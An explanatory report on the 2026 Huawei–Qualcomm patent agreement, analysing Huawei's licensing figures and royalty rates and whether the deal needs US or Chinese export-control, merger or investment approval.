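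Huawei's figure of $6.9 billion is the value of its licence contracts, not the money it has received. ITPro called it cumulative revenue, as did *Huawei’s patent licensing revenue hits $6.9 billion* (Ma, 2026). But Alan Fan called it a cumulative contract amount (累计合同金额) at Huawei's intellectual property forum in Beijing on 24 November, according to *对外专利许可协议累计金额超69亿美元|华为第七届创新和知识产权论坛成功举办* (Legal Daily, 2026). Huawei's English press release, *Invent to Excel, Open to Empower* (2026), also describes it as the value of the company's outbound licensing agreements.

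If a company signs a five-year licence for $20 million a year, Huawei's contract total rises by $100 million at once, but its income rises by only $20 million in the first year.

Huawei's reported income also falls short of $6.9 billion:

| Period | Licensing income | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to mid-2019 | $1.4 billion | Zee Business' *Huawei says it received $1.4 bn in licensing revenue since 2015* |
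| 2019–2021 | $1.2–1.3 billion | ABI Research's *What’s Huawei’s New Patent Strategy?* |
| 2022 | $560 million | TelecomLead's *Huawei reveals royalty rates for patent license programs* |
| 2024 | $630 million | ip fray |
| 2025 | About $800 million | Huawei |

If Huawei earned about $600 million in 2023, an amount between its figures for 2022 and 2024, these sums add up to $5.2–5.3 billion. The total counts the first half of 2019 twice and leaves out the years before 2015, when income was probably small. Even another $800 million in 2026 would bring it to only about $6.1 billion.

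Huawei's $6.9 billion total appears to include the Qualcomm agreement. In October, Huawei said the deal would take the total above that figure once completed, The Business Times reported. By late November, Huawei was saying the total was already above $6.9 billion. It did not say that the deal had closed, so it may have counted the contract before closing.

Subtracting Huawei's past income from $6.9 billion doesn't give the value of the Qualcomm deal, because the remainder also includes future royalties from other licensees. Subtracting a contract total from just before the deal would give a better estimate, but only if Huawei had calculated that total the same way. It is also unclear whether Huawei counts the price of the patents it is selling, or subtracts what it owes Qualcomm.

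### What Huawei charges for its patents

Huawei's published maximum for its essential 5G patents is $2.50 a phone, which is lower than the rates of Qualcomm, Nokia and Ericsson, according to ABI Research. Qualcomm's maximum of $13 is more than five times as high. The difference is smaller for cheap phones because Qualcomm charges a percentage, and its published royalty on a $100 phone is $3.25.

Licensees seem to pay Huawei much less than $2.50 on average. Legal Daily reported that by the end of 2025, makers of more than 3.2 billion 5G devices had licences to Huawei's patents. Huawei's income from all patent licences from 2019 to 2025 was about $3.8 billion, again assuming $600 million for 2023. Even if all of that came from 5G devices, it would be about $1.20 per device. Some licensees pay less because they license patents to Huawei in return, and some devices are not phones. But published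 rates are still a poor guide to what companies pay, which is another reason to treat Qualcomm's $13 as a ceiling.

The companies have not disclosed whether Qualcomm's licence protects customers who build phones with its chips. If it does, the published $2.50 rate can also illustrate what Qualcomm might owe. For every 100 million such phones, Qualcomm would owe up to $250 million at that rate, or $120 million at $1.20 each. At $2.50 each, 260 million phones would offset a $650 million royalty from Huawei.

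With Huawei's $0.50 rate for Wi-Fi 7 added, the maker of a phone that uses both standards could owe up to $3 a phone.

### The HP agreement

Huawei's cross-licence with HP in August 2026 was narrower. ip fray reported that it includes Huawei's patents on several generations of Wi-Fi, and that HP gave Huawei rights to some of its own patents in return. HP already had a licence to Huawei's Wi-Fi 6 patents through Sisvel, which licenses patents from several owners as a package. The new agreement added older Wi-Fi generations, which HP still uses in some printers.

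Scherer (2026) reports in *IP licensing and business* that the companies called their negotiations amicable, although HP also said the deal resolved litigation. The price is not public, and Huawei's $0.50 rate for Wi-Fi 7 doesn't help much in estimating it, because HP also licensed older patents and gave Huawei rights in exchange.

The Qualcomm agreement may well be worth more to Huawei than the HP agreement, because it covers more fields and includes a patent purchase. But it could bring Huawei less net income, because Qualcomm also collects royalties from Huawei, whereas HP probably signed mainly to use Wi-Fi without being sued.

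### How much of Huawei's research does licensing pay for?

Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8% of its revenue, Legal Daily reported. That was about $28 billion, according to ip fray's *Huawei reports 165K active granted patents, 260 license agreements* (2026). Licensing income of $800 million therefore equalled about 3% of the research budget, or roughly ten days of spending. Another $100 million a year from Qualcomm would cover just over one more day.

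Even the full $6.9 billion in contracts would pay for only about three months of Huawei's research at the 2025 rate. Qualcomm depends far more on licensing. Zacks reported that Qualcomm spent $2.68 billion on research in the September quarter, and revenue at QTL, its licensing division, equalled almost half of that.

The $800 million also doesn't subtract what Huawei pays to use other companies' patents. Yicai Global's *Huawei's Patent Licensing Income Tops USD800 Million in 2025, VP Says* (2026) reported that Huawei's annual licensing income first exceeded those payments in 2021. But over its whole history, Huawei had paid nearly three times as much in royalties as it had received, according to ip fray's report on its 2024 results. Both can be true because Huawei paid large royalties for years before its own licensing business grew.

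The Qualcomm agreement could even reduce Huawei's annual licensing surplus. Huawei probably paid Qualcomm little or nothing in 2025, after the old licence lapsed. If Huawei now owes Qualcomm more in royalties each year than Qualcomm pays it, the surplus will shrink, although Huawei will have less reason to fear a lawsuit. The patent sale might hide the drop at first by bringing in a large one-off payment.

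Huawei does not expect licensing to fund most of its research, which also goes into the phones, chips and network equipment it sells. Fan said Huawei does not judge its intellectual property department by profit. He gave it three tasks: winning recognition for the company's inventions, funding the teams that work on technical standards, and protecting inventions that set its products apart. Wireless communications account for 41% of Huawei's patents in force, compared with 13% for AI and computing. Licensing income may cover much of the standards work, but Huawei has not published what those teams cost.

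## How does the deal fit with US and Chinese restrictions, and who must approve it?

US export rules restrict the chips, software and know-how that companies can supply to Huawei, but they don't cover inventions disclosed in published patents. Huawei and Qualcomm can therefore license patents to each other even though Qualcomm can't sell Huawei chips without a government licence. The patent purchase probably has to pass US merger review, and Chinese rules on technology exports may apply too.

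### What the Entity List restricts

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence. It cited a federal indictment that accused Huawei of violating US sanctions on Iran. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant the licences.

The licence requirement applies to everything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which includes American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, as well as some foreign products. Foreign technology is covered if it contains more than a minimum share of US technology, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. For most buyers, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on whether the item is on a separate control list, but exports to Huawei need one even if the item isn't listed.

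In 2020 the department extended the rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then stopped making chips for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip division, so Huawei needed another supplier. That November, Qualcomm received a licence to sell Huawei some products, including 4G phone chips but not 5G ones. Huawei then sold expensive phones without 5G, such as the P50, which used a 4G version of Qualcomm's Snapdragon processor.

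Huawei needed these chips less after August 2023, when it launched a phone with its own 5G-capable processor. By early May 2024, Qualcomm was telling investors that it expected no chip revenue from Huawei after that year. On 7 May the Commerce Department revoked Qualcomm's licence, along with Intel's licence to sell Huawei laptop processors.

The two companies' 2020 patent licence stayed in force through all of this, including for almost eight months after the revocation. Two other American companies, Amazon and HP, have also signed patent agreements with Huawei, according to *Huawei, HP agree to patent cross-licensing deal* (Cheng and Ma, 2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. These agreements are good practical evidence that the department doesn't treat a patent licence as an export.

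### Why export rules treat patents differently

Under section 734.7 of the regulations, technology is "published", and so outside the rules, if the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. Section 734.10 exempts technology that appears in a patent or published application at "any patent office", according to BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*. This includes Chinese patents as well as American ones.

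The exemption makes sense because a patent must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. A Huawei engineer in Shenzhen can already read Qualcomm's US patents online, so requiring an export licence for that information would not keep it secret.

A patent licence only gives permission to use an invention, so neither company has to transfer technology to the other. The Entity List also doesn't stop an American company from paying Huawei. Blocking sanctions are stricter and would stop such payments, but the US Treasury has not imposed them on Huawei.

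Unpublished patent applications are a harder case because patent offices usually keep them confidential for 18 months. Qualcomm could license the future patent to Huawei without sharing the text, but sending the text could count as an export. The rules also exempt some unpublished applications, such as one that an American lawyer prepares entirely from a foreign inventor's own technology and sends abroad for a signature before filing it in the US.

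Section 734.10 also covers work on technical standards. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, some American engineers held back in standards meetings because they feared speaking to Huawei's staff might count as an export. In June 2020 the department changed its rules to let participants share certain technology in those meetings. Without such an exception, American companies would have found it harder to shape the standards their own products must follow.

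These exemptions apply only to export controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), BIS alone decides what the export rules cover, but its decision doesn't affect other regulatory programmes. A patent sale that is exempt from export controls can therefore still need antitrust clearance.

### What would still need an export licence

Applied to Huawei and Qualcomm, the rules probably work as follows:

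| Dealing | Does Qualcomm need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| Huawei uses an invention described in a published Qualcomm patent | No |
| Qualcomm shows Huawei how a published patent matches the published 5G standard | No |
| Qualcomm pays Huawei for patents | No |
| Qualcomm's engineers explain unpublished methods for making an invention work well | Yes |
| Qualcomm sends Huawei chip designs or confidential source code | Yes |
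| Qualcomm sells Huawei a Snapdragon chip | Yes |

A patent on a decoder for polar codes illustrates the difference between the first and fourth rows. The patent might describe the steps of the calculation but leave out the circuit layout that makes the decoder fast on a real chip. Huawei would then have to work out the layout itself, as it would have without the licence.

US export rules don't restrict technical help that Qualcomm receives from Huawei, but they do cover technology located in the United States, wherever it came from. If Huawei sent Qualcomm unpublished details of a chip technique and Qualcomm sent back an improved version, Qualcomm would probably need a licence.

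Nothing public suggests that the deal includes any dealings that need a licence, and Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei has ruled out wider business cooperation.

### Does the deal need US merger review?

The joint text, most of which appears in IT-Online's *Huawei and Qualcomm seal patent licence agreement* (2026), refers to "approvals" but doesn't name a regulator. The plural is standard in deal announcements, so it may not mean that more than one approval is needed. The applicable reviews therefore have to be inferred mainly from the law.

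US merger review is the approval most likely to be needed. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers large purchases of assets, including patents, as well as shares. According to Finance.ua's *Huawei отримала ліцензію на патенти Qualcomm для нової технології виробництва чипів*, Bloomberg reported that the deal is subject to review under the act, which applies to deals worth more than $133.9 million. The article confuses which company is licensing its patents to the other, but TechNode also reported a Hart-Scott-Rodino review.

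The $133.9 million filing threshold gives a rare clue to the price. For this test, the law values assets at their market value or purchase price, whichever is higher. If Bloomberg is right, the patents are probably worth more than the threshold. Neither company has confirmed that it has to file.

The threshold doesn't determine which company pays more overall. Suppose Huawei owes Qualcomm $300 million a year in royalties for five years, after credit for its own patents. Qualcomm would be the net payer only if it paid more than $1.5 billion for the patents it buys. If Huawei owed only $20 million a year, or $100 million in total, a purchase just above the threshold would make Qualcomm the net payer.

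The cross-licence probably doesn't need its own filing. US authorities treat a patent licence as an asset purchase only if it is exclusive, because the owner then gives up the right to license anyone else. Huawei has licensed its patents to many other companies, so Qualcomm's licence is almost certainly non-exclusive, which suggests that only the patent sale needs approval. The companies could still have agreed to start the licence only when the sale closes.

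After both companies file, they normally have to wait 30 days. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information, and can sue to stop a purchase that may substantially reduce competition. They keep the filings confidential, so a long silence wouldn't show that the deal is in trouble.

In 2012 the US Justice Department allowed two acquisitions after examining whether the buyers could use standard-essential patents to shut out competitors. Google was buying Motorola Mobility, and a group that included Apple and Microsoft was buying patents from Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian company.

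A similar review of Qualcomm would probably raise few concerns about data-centre AI, where Qualcomm is a new competitor. Any Wi-Fi patents might get more attention, since Qualcomm is already a major supplier of Wi-Fi chips.

### Does US foreign-investment review apply?

The deal probably doesn't need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines deals that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. CFIUS also examines some smaller foreign investments in businesses that handle critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and certain property purchases. Here the buyer is American, and Huawei isn't acquiring any part of Qualcomm.

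CFIUS has intervened when Huawei was the buyer. In 2010 Huawei paid about $2 million for patents and other assets from 3Leaf, a failing American server company, and hired some of its staff. Huawei gave up the purchase the next year after CFIUS objected. In the 2026 deal, US patents are moving from Huawei to an American company, so the same concern doesn't arise.

Qualcomm's licence to Huawei doesn't seem to qualify either. Early drafts of the 2018 law that expanded the committee's powers would have let it examine some deals in which American companies supplied intellectual property and technical support to foreign ones. Congress dropped that provision and left such transfers to export controls, which exempt published patents.

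The US also restricts some American investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies. Those rules mainly cover equity stakes, joint ventures and some loans. Qualcomm is buying patents and gets no stake in Huawei, so the rules probably don't apply.

### Does the deal need Chinese merger review?

China's merger rules apply when one company gains control of another or of its assets. Since 2024, companies generally have to notify China's market regulator, SAMR, if at least two of the businesses involved each have more than 800 million yuan (nearly $120 million) in annual sales in China. The businesses' combined sales must also exceed 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion yuan in China.

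Huawei and Qualcomm both easily exceed these amounts. But when a company sells only some of its assets, only the sales connected with those assets count. A US patent doesn't apply to products made and sold entirely in China, so Huawei's US patents probably earn little or nothing there. The purchase therefore seems unlikely to reach the threshold.

SAMR can also demand a filing for a deal below the threshold if it might harm competition. In March 2024 it told Qualcomm to file for one such deal, its planned purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of car chips. Qualcomm completed the purchase in June 2025 without filing, and SAMR opened an investigation that October.

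A Chinese review can end a deal or impose conditions on it. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after failing to get China's approval. In 2020 SAMR approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox with seven conditions, two of them confidential, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. The chairman of the US House committee on China later wrote that Nvidia had agreed not to move certain technology to the United States in return for approval. It is unclear whether this was one of the two confidential conditions.

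There is less reason to expect such a fight over Huawei's patents, because Huawei is one of China's most important technology companies and wants the sale to go through. SAMR might still act if Chinese competitors complained that Qualcomm could use the patents against them in the US, but there is no evidence that any have.

### Do Chinese technology-export rules apply?

China's export rules define technology differently from the American ones. Article 2 of its regulations on importing and exporting technology lists patent transfers and licences as ways of moving technology across the border. The regulations cover these even though anyone can read the patents.

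The regulations prohibit the export of some technology and require a licence to export restricted technology. Companies can export everything else freely but have to register the contract. The commerce ministry publishes a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology, which includes some computing techniques and, since 2020, systems that recommend content to individual users.

Without a list of the patents, nobody outside the companies can check them against the catalogue. Most ordinary patents on chips or networks probably fall into the free group, in which case Huawei would have to register the deal but wouldn't need approval. If even a few describe restricted techniques, Huawei might need an export licence for them.

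The rules cover technology that leaves China, so they might not apply if a Huawei subsidiary outside the country owns the patents. The companies have not said which part of Huawei owns them.

China separately reviews transfers of intellectual property from Chinese companies to foreigners. Under trial rules from 2018, officials consider national security and the effect on China's ability to develop key technologies. The rules apply to rights held in China and cover licences only if they are exclusive, so the sale of US patents and a non-exclusive cross-licence both seem to fall outside them. The review could apply if Huawei were also selling the matching Chinese patents, but the companies mentioned only US patents.

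US merger review is the only approval that press reports suggest the deal needs. It may also need a Chinese export licence, but CFIUS review and the 2018 Chinese transfer review probably don't apply. Chinese merger review is unlikely unless SAMR asks for a filing.

### How have officials and politicians reacted?

Between 5 October and early December 2026, neither the US Congress nor the Commerce Department appears to have commented publicly on the deal. Press reports on the announcement don't quote any Chinese ministry, but this is weaker evidence of silence because Chinese ministries often answer questions at briefings that foreign media don't report.

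The South Korean site iNews24 expected tensions between the US and China to affect the approval, since an American company is buying US patents from a Chinese one. US merger reviews formally assess a deal's effect on competition, which limits the role of foreign policy. But a president who wanted to stop the deal could try to use emergency economic powers instead.

In Blaze Media's *Qualcomm has a China problem. America has a Qualcomm problem* (2026), the commentator and retired Air Force colonel Rob Maness urged Congress and the administration to examine Qualcomm's ties to China, including the Huawei agreement. He asked why sensitive technology partnerships were deepening while Huawei faced a federal trial in New York over alleged racketeering, fraud and intellectual property theft. Huawei has pleaded not guilty.

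Maness's best evidence is that companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for $18.1 billion, or 42%, of Qualcomm's revenue in fiscal 2026. Qualcomm therefore has a lot to lose if China's government turns against it. As Maness acknowledges, the figure doesn't show where customers finally sold the devices, and Chinese phone makers sell many of them abroad.

He is less convincing when he calls the patent agreement a technology partnership, since the companies have announced no joint work. But Congress has examined licences from Chinese companies before. In 2023 two House committee chairmen began investigating Ford's plan to make batteries with technology licensed from the Chinese company CATL.

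### Earlier attempts to limit Huawei's patent claims

In June 2019, reports emerged that Huawei had asked the American phone company Verizon to pay more than $1 billion for over 230 patents. Days later Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would have stopped companies on certain US government watch lists from seeking relief under US patent law, including by suing for infringement. Huawei would have kept its US patents but lost its main way to make other companies pay to use them.

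Rubio argued that Huawei was using patent claims to retaliate against the United States. Huawei's chief legal officer, Song Liuping, said the proposal would be a disaster for global innovation. The proposal could also have exposed American companies to similar treatment in China, where Qualcomm owns many patents and has many licensees. International trade rules generally require countries to protect foreign patent owners as well as their own, so China would have had grounds to object.

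Congress left the amendment out of the final defence act, which became law in December 2019, so Huawei's patent rights were unchanged. Huawei sued Verizon in Texas in February 2020, and the companies settled in 2021. The act did make it harder to remove Huawei from the Entity List. The commerce secretary must first certify, among other things, that Huawei has resolved the charges that led to its listing.

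The amendment may still help explain why Huawei would sell US patents. If Congress passed a similar law, Huawei's remaining US patents would lose much of their value, while those Qualcomm had already bought would probably keep theirs, because an American company could enforce them. Selling now would protect Huawei against that risk, though neither company has given this as a reason.

### Does the deal undermine the US restrictions?

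Agreements like this can be read as a sign that American companies are paying for Chinese technology despite the sanctions. Cheng and Ma made that argument about the HP licence in August 2026, before the Qualcomm deal. They quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who said American companies were finding it harder to avoid Huawei's technology. He argued that Washington could restrict shipments of chips and equipment but could not reverse the wider trend towards global cooperation in technology.

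Cheng and Ma also reported that China's royalty income from abroad rose 26.3% in 2025. This supports the idea that foreign companies are paying more for Chinese inventions, but the figure covers the whole country, and the income grew from a much smaller base than China's royalty payments abroad.

Mint's *Huawei, Qualcomm sign multi-year patent deal covering 5G, AI and computing* also described the agreement as coming despite years of US restrictions. It said the restrictions had pushed Huawei to spend more on research, which had made patents a more important part of its business.

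Wang's point is strongest for standard-essential patents, because Qualcomm's 5G chips can't avoid using them. But that would be so even without sanctions, and many of Huawei's 5G patents come from work it did before 2019. The purchase of AI and computing patents is better evidence that an American company wants Huawei's newer technology, since no standard forces Qualcomm to use it. Qualcomm may want those patents mainly to use in lawsuits or to settle its royalty talks with Huawei, though.

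The other reading is that the deal is ordinary licensing and leaves the restrictions unchanged. InfoCity's *Huawei и Qualcomm заключили масштабное патентное соглашение* (2026) described the contract as purely legal and noted that Qualcomm still can't supply Huawei with processors. This fits the export rules, which exempted published patents long before the deal. InfoCity also claimed that the agreement guarantees continued development on shared global standards. That claim goes too far, because an agreement between two companies not to sue each other can't stop governments or other companies from splitting the standards.

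The two readings are compatible, because the US restrictions limit what Huawei can buy and were not designed to stop it from earning money from patents. The second describes the legal position more accurately, but the first has some merit because any payment from Qualcomm helps fund a company the US government is trying to hold back. Licensing income would, however, cover only a small part of Huawei's research budget.
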